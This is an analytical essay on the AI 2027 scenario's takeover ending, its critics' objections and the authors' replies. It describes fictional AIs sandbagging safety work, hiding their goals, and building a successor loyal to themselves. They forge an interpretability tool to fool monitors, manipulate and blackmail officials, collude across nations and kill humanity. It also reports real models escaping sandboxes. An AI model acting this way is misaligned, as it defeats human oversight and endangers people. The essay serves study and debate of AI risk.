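# The AI takeover in the AI 2027 scenario, its critics and the authors' replies

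## What AI 2027 says and what its authors claim for it

AI 2027 is a scenario, with dates, of how artificial intelligence might develop from 2025 to 2030. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it online on 3 April 2025. In one of its two endings, AI systems win the trust of the leading AI company and of the American and Chinese governments, build an economy of robots, and in 2030 kill nearly everyone. Most critics dispute how soon this could begin. Fewer have examined the takeover itself, which depends on several separate assumptions about trust, factories and weapons.

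Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen founded an AI policy group, and Romeo Dean, then a Harvard student, produced the forecasts of computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them readable.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues say they wrote *AI 2027* (2025) one period at a time, starting from the present and asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started again, many times over. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people.

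Numerical forecasts accompany the story, but Lifland said in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety, that the two are connected more loosely than readers might suppose. The authors finished the forecasts of dates late in the project, when moving the plot by a year would have meant a great deal of rewriting, so those forecasts mostly explain the authors' reasoning after the fact. An error in them therefore does not invalidate the story, but they also support it less firmly than the graphs might suggest.

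The authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed to them the most plausible continuation. They added the slowdown ending to show how humans might keep control from the same starting point. Lifland told AXRP that they also added it because a single ending would have made them look more certain than they were. He said they had tried to write a good ending in which solving the safety problem takes longer than two or three months, but could not make the politics believable.

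### The story up to October 2027

The companies in AI 2027 are fictional. OpenBrain is the leading American developer, three to nine months ahead of its domestic rivals, and DeepCent is its Chinese counterpart. OpenBrain uses its AIs mainly for AI research. An AI that speeds up research helps produce a better AI, which speeds up research further, and this feedback is called an intelligence explosion. AI 2027 measures the speedup with a progress multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, a week of work with AI improves the company's algorithms as much as a week and a half without it.

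Agent-1 reaches a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026. Agent-2 raises it to 3 in January 2027, and China steals Agent-2 a month later. By March OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which codes better than any human engineer. The multiplier is still only 4, because Agent-3 is weaker at choosing what to investigate and experiments use up scarce computing power. Agent-4, which arrives in September, does AI research better than any human. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of it at about 50 times human thinking speed and makes a year's algorithmic progress every week. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task, follows in December.

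OpenBrain trains each of these systems to follow a written specification of goals and rules, but its researchers cannot inspect the network to check what it has learned. An AI is misaligned when its goals differ from those its makers tried to give it. In the story, ordinary training is enough to cause misalignment. Most of the training rewards success at hard tasks. A small part rewards honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable questions, the graders cannot tell honest claims from ones that only look honest. As a result, Agent-3 flatters its users and hides its failures, though it does not plot against anyone. Agent-4 does plot, and its drives are roughly to continue research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid shutdown. It stays in its datacenter and keeps doing useful work so that it will get to design the next system, Agent-5, which it plans to build to serve Agent-4.

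OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that Agent-4 is scheming, but no proof. When they add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies do better on some safety research, which would make sense if the undisturbed model had been deliberately doing that work badly. Probes that pick up crude signals from the network's internal activity indicate that it is thinking about deception and takeover, sometimes during unrelated tasks, but probes can give false alarms. Experiments with deliberately misaligned models show only that the company's methods could not reliably detect or remove scheming if it were there. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that a real company might very well notice nothing.

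In October a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*. Amid the outcry, the government joins the company's leaders on an Oversight Committee. Worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4, but their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. The story then splits into two endings. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts the copies of Agent-4 off from one another, catches them in contradictory lies, shuts the system down and goes back to AIs whose reasoning people can read. Humans stay in charge, though in practice a small committee holds the power. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on, and events then run as follows.

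| Date | Race ending |
|---|---|
| November 2027 | Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to protect its own interests, and OpenBrain puts Agent-5 to work inside the company. |
| December 2027 | Agent-5 advises leading members of Congress, cabinet officials and generals. This is probably the last month in which humans could have kept control. |
| 2028 | OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public. The United States and China open special economic zones, where ordinary rules do not apply, for factories under AI management. |
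| 2029 | The two countries sign a treaty and replace their AIs with a joint successor, Consensus-1. |
| Early 2030 | The robot economy, made up of machines that mostly build more machines, outgrows the zones and spreads into land where people live. |
| Mid-2030 | Consensus-1 kills almost all humans with biological weapons. |

### What the authors claim

On the website for the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, the authors say that their goal is predictive accuracy and that the story is not a recommendation. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year for the arrival of superhuman AI at the time of publication, but that their medians, the dates by which they thought arrival as likely as not, were somewhat later. They never claimed that it would probably arrive in 2027. Lifland told AXRP that his median for AI at the level of top human experts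 had been around 2031 and that Kokotajlo's had been 2028.

The two measures differ because many things can go wrong. In its round-up of reactions to *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project imagines a 30% chance each of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest. None of these is likely enough to be included in a story built from likely next steps. If they are independent, though, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A story that always takes the most probable step will therefore run more smoothly, and usually faster, than real events do.

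The authors' confidence also falls as the story goes on. Up to the end of 2026 they were mostly extending trends in computing power and test scores. For 2027 they thought progress up to five times slower or faster was plausible. The whole takeover comes after the October branch point, and from there on they are guessing at the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans in most fields. The AI Futures Project compares this to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player.

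The authors are more confident in some parts of the takeover than in others. According to Lifland, they wrote down what they thought most likely on the large questions, such as whether the AIs would be misaligned and how far governments would step in, and filled in the details knowing that each was improbable. He put the chance that Agent-4 would end up with the particular goals it has in the scenario at 10% or 20%. He places the point of no return in late 2027 and thinks the AIs' victory is overdetermined after that. But he told AXRP that he puts the chance of a misaligned AI killing all humans below 50%, partly because keeping them alive would take so few of its resources, and that many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote. Showing that the 2030 attack would fail would therefore refute the scenario's best-known scene, but not the claim its authors care about most, which is that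 people would lose control.

### The dispute over dates

The dates matter to the takeover because a later or slower intelligence explosion leaves people more time to notice a misaligned AI and act. Max Harms, who wrote *Thoughts on AI 2027* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, recalls Kokotajlo saying he would be much less pessimistic if superintelligence came after 2030.

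The most detailed criticism came from a computational physicist who blogs as titotal. The authors' timeline model extends a trend in the length of coding tasks that AIs can complete, as measured by the research organisation METR. Lifland gave 45% of the weight to a curve on which each doubling of that length takes less time than the one before, 10% less in the original version. Titotal pointed out that if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the doublings together, however many, fit into 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, so the curve reaches infinity in under four years whatever task length it starts from. Peter Johnson, another critic, joked that even a sloth with an abacus would get there. The AI Futures Project conceded that the curve was a quick fix but said that it applied only to the recent trend. Lifland also argues that an AI better than humans at everything must eventually manage tasks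 of any length, so the curve has to shoot upwards at some point. That seems right, but it doesn't settle when, and he admitted to AXRP that the shape of the curve is very hard to set. Revisions in July 2025 pushed the model's median back by a year and a half.

Steve Newman, who also criticised the pace, objected to the intelligence explosion itself. The authors estimate that human researchers would take about a century to reach full superintelligence, and the scenario's AIs do it in about a year. Newman cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job that can't be sped up limits how fast the whole can go. If just 0.4% of the work stayed at human speed, research could never go more than 250 times faster. The authors endorsed a reply by Ryan Greenblatt, another writer on AI risk, who argued that once AIs surpass the best human researchers at every part of the job, no part remains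 that only humans can do. Computing power for experiments could still be a bottleneck, but he guessed that much better judgement about which experiments to run might make a fixed stock of chips more than 100 times as useful. His first argument answers Newman's point about tasks, but his guess about experiments extrapolates far beyond the human range, as he made plain. The disagreement since then has been about that guess.

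In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. As Patel reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AIs more competent than any human expert, and Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. Erdil doubted that better software alone, on a fixed pool of chips and data, could keep the feedback going for long, and his median for full automation was 2040. Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027. He also corrected Patel for describing him as expecting AI to kill everybody within a few years, saying that people will probably lose control unless the companies slow down substantially.

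Lifland and Kokotajlo reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress by February 2026 had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. The best score on a standard test of software repair was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the forecast of 85%. An update in July 2026 raised the estimate of the overall pace to about 75%. At the February pace, the leap from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes place during 2027 in the scenario, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. This is a respectable record for such a specific forecast, but it covers the trend-based opening of the scenario and is no test of the predictions about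 what a superintelligence would do.

The authors' expectations have moved both later and earlier. After publication, Kokotajlo's median for top-expert AI moved later, from 2028 to 2030. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median for the full automation of coding moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In July 2026 the group published a second scenario, *AI 2040* (2026), which Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues present as a recommendation, though readers sometimes take it for a postponement of the first. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

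### Where the critics aim

Titotal, Johnson, Newman and Erdil all criticize how the scenario reaches superintelligence, and mostly don't address what happens afterwards. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, instead questions the final steps, asking whether people in a world with such advanced technology would be so helpless against an attack.

Harms, unlike the other critics, accepts the outcome. He expects events to move slightly more slowly, with fiercer competition between companies and more political chaos, and puts the loss of control mostly in 2028. But he calls the race ending the only realistic one and finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending. He doubts that Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would take misalignment as seriously as the slowdown requires. He also expects that Agent-4 would foresee the risk of a shutdown and escape from its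 datacenter first.

Wei Dai, a commenter on the scenario, raised the related question of why Agent-4 lets the researchers cut its copies off from one another in the slowdown ending, when it runs OpenBrain's network security and ought to know that they have caught it. Kokotajlo called this a good objection. In the AI Futures Project's round-up, he suggested that Agent-4 might be brilliant at research but poor at office politics, or that the committee might act before it could react. He added that if Agent-4 were good enough at politics to save itself, the result would be the scenario's race ending.

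## How the AIs win trust and why no rival stops them

In the race ending of AI 2027, the Oversight Committee votes to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain then edits the specification and retrains the model a little, and the warning signs disappear because Agent-4 has become more careful, though its aims stay the same. Over the next two years, Agent-4's successors gain control of the company, both governments and both militaries, and people willingly hand over nearly all of it.

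### From Agent-4 to Consensus-1

OpenBrain assigns Agent-4 to help design its successor, Agent-5. Like its makers, Agent-4 has to work out how to build a more capable system that shares its aims. OpenBrain has about ten human specialists working on that problem, while Agent-4 can use all its copies. Agent-4 can easily hide its work, because research on making Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 looks much like research on making Agent-5 loyal to the specification. When weaker AIs flag a suspicious statement and the humans ask about it, Agent-4 pretends that the science is too complicated for them to understand. It hasn't worked out what its own mix of drives amounts to, so it gives Agent-5 a single goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4, and leaves the details for later.

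OpenBrain puts Agent-5 to work in November 2027 with older models watching it. Agent-2 does most of the monitoring but isn't capable enough to catch Agent-5, and Agent-4 is on Agent-5's side. Agent-5 learns from the company's email and chat what would alarm or reassure the committee, and it makes sure that only reassuring evidence turns up. It builds a fake interpretability tool, software that is supposed to show what a network is thinking. The tool gives correct answers in every test case, then falsely reports that the model's thoughts are harmless, and people who suspect a trick sound like conspiracy theorists.

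By December, senior officials talk to Agent-5 for hours a day through a video avatar, and those who refuse lose influence to rivals who accept. Its advice is excellent but slightly biased. It also brokers favours, for instance by suggesting that a senator might be persuaded if an official backed something she wants.

The authors think Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup at this point. It holds back because people could probably still switch it off, and they have nuclear weapons and more physical power. An AI that wants the resources of distant galaxies loses only a tiny fraction of them by starting a few years late, but could lose everything in a failed coup. So Agent-5 mostly follows the rules, and blackmails an official only when it is extremely sure of getting away with it. An AI with a deadline, such as one that expected its makers to replace it next month or a rival to overtake it,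 would have much less reason to wait.

Rivalry between the US and China also helps the AIs gain power. In November 2027 China, three months behind, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, and OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why he would stop while winning. In 2028 Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is using DeepCent's models to build new weapons and the means for a nuclear first strike. It promises an answer within months, and the generals agree to take humans out of the loop despite their discomfort. The Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing, and each side's AI gains an army. China's DeepCent-2 has already recognised what Agent-5 is doing, since it would do the same, and the two have agreed to support each other against the humans.

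The 2029 treaty makes the AIs' bargain official. In public, the two countries agree to replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, meant to help both nations flourish. AI 2027 explains why even enemies might accept such a treaty. Each side monitors the other while the replacement goes ahead in stages. A country that cheats when the change is 30% complete has to fight all of its opponent's machines and the 30% of its own that already run the new AI. Secret datacenters are risky too, because the new AI will hunt for them. The scheme doesn't require goodwill, but it does require someone who can check Consensus-1's real goals, and by 2029 only the AIs can do that. The two AIs design it to serve themselves. Once it is running, no rival AI is left, and it waits again while people trust it more with each week that passes without trouble.

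### Does the plot need a master persuader?

The election forecaster Nate Silver, who had commented on a draft of the scenario, discussed it with the psychologist and writer Maria Konnikova on their podcast Risky Business, in the episode *Will AI Radically Change the World by 2027?* (2025). Silver doubted that AIs would be as persuasive as they are in the scenario. He said that people are stubborn and weigh a claim by who is making it. He argued that they will know they are dealing with an AI that wants something, much as a poker player knows to ignore a chatty opponent.

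Konnikova, who also plays poker, disagreed with him. She said poker players know their opponents are trying to deceive them, but the best con artists seem like pleasant people who want nothing. An AI could shift someone's view just by how it summarised a research report. She added that intelligent people who fall for a con often insist afterwards that nobody fooled them. That fits OpenBrain's committee, which had decided months earlier that Agent-4 was probably fine.

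Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that their overall forecast stays the same even if AI turns out to be poor at manipulation. In an appendix to the scenario, they say the story would still make sense if Agent-5 had only the political skill of a typical corporate lobbyist. Alexander thinks AIs could surpass any human at persuasion, and he gives a statistical argument in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. If charisma had a natural limit close to Bill Clinton's level, he argues, many people would be clustered near it. Instead, a few stand out at the far end of a bell curve, which suggests that the limit is well beyond them. But he too says that little in the plot depends on this.

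The reply answers Silver, but it depends on Agent-5's forged evidence going undetected. An average lobbyist can win when the client's case looks sound, but no lobbyist could make it look sound by building an interpretability tool that passes every test and gives false results when it matters. The reply therefore assumes that people could not check an AI's safety without relying on AI, which is open to question. Lifland raised this in a comment on Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), which reposts Buterin's essay with replies. He wrote that the AIs would have to stop humans from discovering how to evaluate them. A superintelligence could probably manage this, he thought, but an AI only somewhat beyond human level might find it a serious constraint. In the scenario, the period between Agent-4's arrival and superintelligence lasts only about three months.

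Silver's other complaint was that the scenario neglected politics. He expected a substantial backlash, since AI frightens voters in both parties, and he didn't think the president in the story resembled Donald Trump at all. Alexander's essay contains a partial answer: if events move this fast, there is no time for a popular movement or even for legislation, and safety depends on a handful of people inside the companies. In the scenario, most Americans do favour talks with China in November 2027, but their opinion has no effect.

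### One leader or several

In the race ending, nobody of comparable ability argues against Agent-5, although lobbyists usually face other lobbyists. Several critics thought this unrealistic. Harms, in his essay for MIRI, called it very wrong to put one company three months or more ahead, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are "largely within spitting distance of each other". Knowledge spreads between companies because researchers change employers and talk at parties, companies publish results, and spies steal secrets. He pointed out that OpenAI once had a clear lead and lost it.

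Kokotajlo and colleagues answered that most industries have a technological leader, if only by a few months, and that an intelligence explosion would turn a short lead into a large gap in ability. At Agent-4's rate of a year's progress every week, a two-month lead equals roughly nine years of progress at the ordinary rate. This estimate assumes no leaks, but Harms expects them.

Recent rankings support Harms on the starting position. On 27 October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), which combines many tests of AI models into one index, gave Anthropic's best model 58 points, OpenAI's 57 and Google's 50. A day later Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Google first with 59. By 18 November Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) had Google third with 61, behind new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Google had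 been far behind earlier in the year. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that Google's September model scored 23 points more than its previous model above the cheaper Flash class, and drew level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Under the revised tests of late October those two models were seven points apart, so small differences on the index don't mean much.

None of this tests the claim about an intelligence explosion, which is about what happens to a small lead once AIs do most of the research. The index also covers only models that outsiders can try. Kokotajlo said he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier during the explosion. But at least one of them would also need an aligned AI, and he expects the extra work of building one to set a company back by more than three months.

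Buterin objects more broadly that AI 2027 gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's abilities stay roughly where they were, even though the scenario has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. If technology advances that far, he argued, other people will have some of it too. To counter persuasion by AIs, he proposed AI advisers that run on a person's own device and are loyal to that person. A slightly weaker superintelligence would then help its user see through a stronger one. He admitted that getting such advisers to everyone in time would be very hard, but thought it might be enough to equip the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions, many of whom already consult several AIs.

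Kokotajlo replied that in the race ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. A small company might manage it for a human-level system in 2028, but that would be too late, and OpenBrain might lobby for rules to hinder it. DeepCent's AI might be strong enough to act as an adviser, but it is also misaligned, and American leaders would not trust it anyway. He imagines the leading American companies buying up, partnering with or crushing the others during 2028. Marvellous technologies would still appear, but nearly all would come from AIs working together towards misaligned goals.

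Weaker AIs from outside the leading companies also seem unlikely to do much to stop a takeover. Alexander estimates that freely downloadable models are a year or two behind the leaders, and the whole intelligence explosion takes about that long. Artificial Analysis found the best such model 12 points behind in October 2026, up from 3, though a change of tests may explain part of the increase. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, doubted that protective AI would arrive in time even where it was feasible. He asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of the delusions that chatbots can encourage.

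Kokotajlo's answer is coherent, but part of it isn't in the story. He acknowledged that the race ending doesn't really discuss what happens to OpenBrain's American rivals. In the slowdown ending, the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets him direct private industry, to shut down the five next-largest projects, and OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. The heads of those companies go along with the shutdown, though they are far less confident in OpenBrain's safety record than OpenBrain is. In the race ending they would be natural opponents of Agent-5, with money, expertise and access to officials, and nobody explains how Agent-5 overcomes them.

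### Why the AIs side with each other

Having more AI companies would help less if all their AIs turned out misaligned and cooperated with each other. Abram Demski, who also commented on Buterin's essay, thought this likely even with hundreds of developers, since they would all train on similar data with similar methods. Lukas Finnveden, who writes about AI risk, argued that several misaligned superintelligences would have the motive and the ability to overthrow humanity and share the gains. He said the American government might well buy military AI from more than one company, but those systems could collude too.

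Tom Davidson, another researcher in the same exchange, asked why an AI would make its deal with other AIs and not with humans. A single defector could expose all the other AIs. Humans can make their offers openly and are committed to upholding their legal institutions, whereas an AI that proposes a coup is planning to lie and break the law, which makes its promises less credible. Davidson compared such alliances to revolutionaries who turn on one another after destroying the rule of law. Humans might also need to offer an AI only a modest share of resources, if each additional share matters less to it than the one before.

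Finnveden favoured offering deals but didn't expect them to reliably prevent a takeover. He thought it less than 50% likely that humans would make a credible offer of a large share of all future resources, even if that would be enough. The AIs also wouldn't have to rely on promises, because they could arrange for each to keep some bargaining power afterwards. He added that once AIs are capable enough, people probably couldn't judge which of two factions was lying about the other. Davidson accepted that superintelligent AIs would learn to make useful deals while humans might not. But he thought that a few people could fund an offer, and that some evidence, such as an AI's attempt to copy itself out of its datacenter, would be clear to anyone. Thane Ruthenis, a third participant, rejected the idea entirely, arguing that humans can't enforce a bargain with a superintelligence and that it would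 rig any tool it gave them for checking up on it.

Davidson's argument seems strongest for AIs close to human level, whose accusations people could still check. DeepCent-2 is such an AI in early 2028, when it is only mildly superhuman. It is also weaker than Agent-5, so it has more to lose if its partner cheats, and China's leader is already frightened of misalignment. *AI 2027* covers the agreement between the two AIs in about a sentence and doesn't explain why DeepCent-2 never goes to the leader. A reasonable guess is that doing so would have drawn suspicion on itself, but much of the plot depends on that guess.

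Kokotajlo asked Davidson to write five pages showing how humans might win this way. He had already challenged Buterin to write an alternative scenario ending around 2035, with a page on defences people could start building now, a page on where events diverge, and up to three on how the misaligned AIs fail. He predicted that Buterin would get stuck on the loyal advisers, because nobody could build them until 2028, when OpenBrain and Agent-5 might already be undermining whoever tried. The request is fair because many of the objections rely on somebody building something in time, and a dated story would show whether they could. But a critic can show that a step is improbable without knowing what would happen instead.

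### Would a company act on the warnings?

The AIs must also avoid inventing anything that would let people defend themselves. Davidson thought OpenBrain's staff might notice the AIs holding back. They could ask the AI for the 50 most promising lines of defensive research and ask human experts for another 50. If the experts came up with an excellent idea that the AI had missed, the staff would have reason to suspect it was holding back, and the company could train it to stop.

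Kokotajlo answered by analogy that outside experts could list ten reforms to stop OpenAI from gathering too much power, and quite possibly OpenAI would be carrying out none of them. Some people would conclude that the company was sinister, but most would see an ordinary disagreement about priorities. Finnveden replied that OpenAI would give way if the government and most of civil society pressed it, and that OpenBrain has that kind of power over its own AIs. Kokotajlo conceded the point for a company that distrusts its AI, but said he had been imagining leaders who trust their AI, with only a few junior employees worried.

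So the argument depends on whether leaders would keep trusting a model after warnings, and Harms thinks they would. He expects the warnings to be so ambiguous that people in power learn to ignore them, and he predicted that when AIs began trying to escape their datacenters, hardly anyone except alignment researchers would care.

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is evidence against that last prediction. In August the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cited early signs that the forthcoming Astra model might reach the company's critical threshold for hacking ability. In September another agent got around the company's internet restrictions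 and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI then stopped training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). On 28 September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", Beaumont reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).

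The government has encouraged the companies, but it has also tried to slow at least one release. In June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer, as Stan reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026).

OpenAI took these steps despite close competition from Anthropic and Google, the kind of pressure OpenBrain cites as its reason for continuing. That makes OpenBrain's choice look less inevitable. But OpenAI had clearer evidence to act on. An agent that reaches a forbidden website has plainly broken a rule, whereas the evidence against Agent-4 is only suggestive. The government's request and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra also concerned release to customers, while Agent-4 does its damage inside the company. The September pause is the closest parallel to what OpenBrain's worried researchers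 ask for, because it covered use as well as training.

Seven weeks after holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Artificial Analysis ranked second in the world. In AI 2027, OpenBrain also fixes its model until the warning signs go away. On release day, outsiders would be unable to tell a model that no longer has a fault from one that has learned to hide it.

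## How fast a robot economy could grow

Even with people's trust, the AIs in the race ending at first need humans to run the power stations, mine the ore and replace failed chips. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025, Kokotajlo said that misaligned AIs wouldn't want a war with humans who maintain their computers. They could act openly only once their robots could do this work without people. The scenario allows about two and a half years for this, from superintelligence in December 2027 to the attack in mid-2030.

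When AXRP's host asked why a superintelligence would wait so long, Lifland said the AI 2027 team hadn't thought much about the exact timing. He added that the AI would want to be extremely confident that its industrial base could survive without people, and that it is hard to predict how quickly robots could build that base.

### The buildout in the story

When the special economic zones open in 2028, Wall Street invests trillions of dollars in them, and people who have lost their jobs to AI move there for very high pay. Agent-5 directs these workers through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that a company could hire people who know nothing about construction, and a superintelligence watching through their phones would tell them where each part goes.

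Some of the new factories make consumer goods or weapons, but most make equipment for more factories. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. The authors estimate that a zone economy cut off from the outside world would double in size about every year. Trade makes it grow faster, because at first the zones can buy what they need from the human economy and strip its old equipment for parts.

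By late 2029 the zones are overcrowded, and new ones open around the world. By early 2030 robots and factories fill all of them and large parts of the ocean. Consensus-1 then spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, until it finds the remaining humans too much of an obstacle.

### The authors' case for short doubling times

In an appendix, AI 2027 starts from the Second World War, when American car plants switched to making aircraft and tanks. It imagines a similar switch to making robots, about five times faster because superintelligences manage it. The robots help build better factories, which make better robots, until the robot economy is as large as the human one. The robot economy then has to find its own energy and raw materials, so it has built mining machines and solar panels in advance.

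AI 2027 then compares the growth rates of several things. The human economy doubles about every 20 years, and China's has at times doubled in less than ten. A car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. Some plants and insects double their numbers in weeks, and bacteria do so in hours. AI 2027 also describes an imaginary artificial alga that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans in two months. The story itself assumes something much slower, with growth speeding up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly 32 times, over a few years.

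The car-factory figure rests on a rough calculation. Tesla's Shanghai plant makes about 750,000 vehicles a year at around two tons each, or 1.5 million tons. The authors guessed the plant's weight by comparing it with the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet of floor. At the same weight per square foot, the plant's 4.5 million square feet would weigh about 590,000 tons, so it would produce its own weight in cars in less than five months.

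But a car plant mostly assembles parts that other companies have made. The calculation leaves out the mines, steelworks, power stations and chip plants behind each car, all of which a self-sufficient robot economy would have to reproduce. It also counts a ton of concrete as equal to a ton of precision machinery. The calculation shows that final assembly need not be slow, but it can't give a doubling time for a whole economy.

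The comparison with living things is weaker still. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that it gives an upper bound on growth. Grass doubles every few weeks on sunlight and a little water, so machines that did the same would break no law of physics. That is true, but it doesn't show how to build such machines or how long designing them would take. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, calls growth rates in biology weak evidence on their own.

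The 32-fold speedup also goes beyond some of the literature the authors cite. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, considered whether automation could speed up world growth about tenfold, which would mean a doubling time of around two years. They took this seriously mainly because an economy can manufacture AI workers but not people.

### Would the robots fill the Earth by 2030?

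AI 2027 gives no production figures for 2030, but its assumptions allow a rough estimate. An economy growing 32 times faster than one that doubles every 20 years would double about every seven and a half months. Starting from a million robots a month at the end of 2028, output would reach about 5 million a month by mid-2030. The zones would have built about 46 million robots in those 18 months, or one for every three square kilometres of the world's land.

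The factories would not take up much room either. In a study for Epoch AI, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that a robot plant could make about 0.09 humanoid robots per square foot each year. At that rate, the assembly plants for 5 million robots a month would cover around 64 square kilometres, slightly more than Manhattan.

The number of robots is a poor guide to the size of the whole economy, since solar farms and mines need far more land than assembly plants do. But even if the zones had covered 1,000 square kilometres by the end of 2028, they would have to grow 15,000-fold to cover a tenth of the world's land by mid-2030, doubling about every 40 days. The authors think such rates may eventually be possible, and doubling times could shorten as the machines improve. But doubling every 40 days is several times faster than the growth they say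 the story depicts.

The crowded planet of 2030 therefore looks like the least well-supported part of the buildout. The takeover could happen without it, because the AIs only need to be self-sufficient, not short of land. But it matters to the timing, because Consensus-1 attacks when humans get in its way, and at the authors' own growth rate humans probably wouldn't be in its way by mid-2030.

### Turning car factories into robot factories

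Alexander told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had argued with Kokotajlo over whether production could reach a million robots a month within a year. He said OpenAI was already worth more than all American carmakers except Tesla combined, so a company with superintelligence could afford to buy the carmakers' factories. The fastest conversion he and Kokotajlo could find was the wartime switch from cars to bombers, which took about three years from the decision until the factories were producing a bomber an hour. Alexander called that process "a comedy of errors", full of mistakes that a superintelligence would avoid, and guessed that if everything went right, it might go three times faster and take about a year.

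The appendix uses a factor of five where Alexander used three. Kokotajlo explained the higher figure to 80,000 Hours. He argued that if Elon Musk can build up an industry twice as fast as other leading industrialists, human ability is probably not close to any limit, and a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk. Multiplying the two gives at least four, and the authors guessed five. This is a reason to expect some speedup from better management, but it can't be used to estimate how much of the remaining time goes on things that management doesn't change, such as waiting for specialised machine tools.

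Patel objected that a humanoid robot is much more complicated than a wartime bomber. Alexander replied that modern car factories are also much more advanced than the ones that switched to making bombers.

Recent factory projects suggest that the conversion could be quick. Denain and Rivière found that Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and that Ford converted a large plant in Louisville to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. New plants in the West usually take two years or more. Once American wartime production was under way, fighter plane output rose 2.8-fold a year and tank output almost 4.5-fold, doubling about every eight months and every five and a half months respectively. Human managers reached the scenario's growth rate with 1940s technology, but only for single products and by taking steel, workers and factory space from the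 rest of the economy. A robot economy can grow that way until it has used up the resources it can take from other sectors.

A million robots a month is also far above current production of the useful kinds. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 570,000 robotic arms and 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Twelve million robots a year would be about 21 times the number of arms and 750 times the number of humanoids. The world also made 33 million wheeled robots, but most of those were vacuum cleaners.

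A shortage of parts could limit robot production even if the factories were ready. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful, but each humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, the precision gears that turn a motor's fast spin into enough force to move a limb. Denain and Rivière calculate that the existing supply of some types would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if it all went to them. They think a surge in demand could raise reducer output 10- to 30-fold by 2030, since reducers are much easier to make than computer chips.

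Denain and Rivière conclude that if robots suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Five to ten million looks plausible, and more than 15 million would require unusual luck. The scenario reaches 12 million robots a year two years earlier. The comparison is slightly unfair to the scenario, because its robots include diggers, vehicles and factory arms, many of which are simpler than humanoids. Denain and Rivière also assume that humans run everything, and they leave out robots that build robots. To match the scenario, a superintelligence would have to speed up this human-run buildout roughly threefold, if most of the machines were as complex as humanoids.

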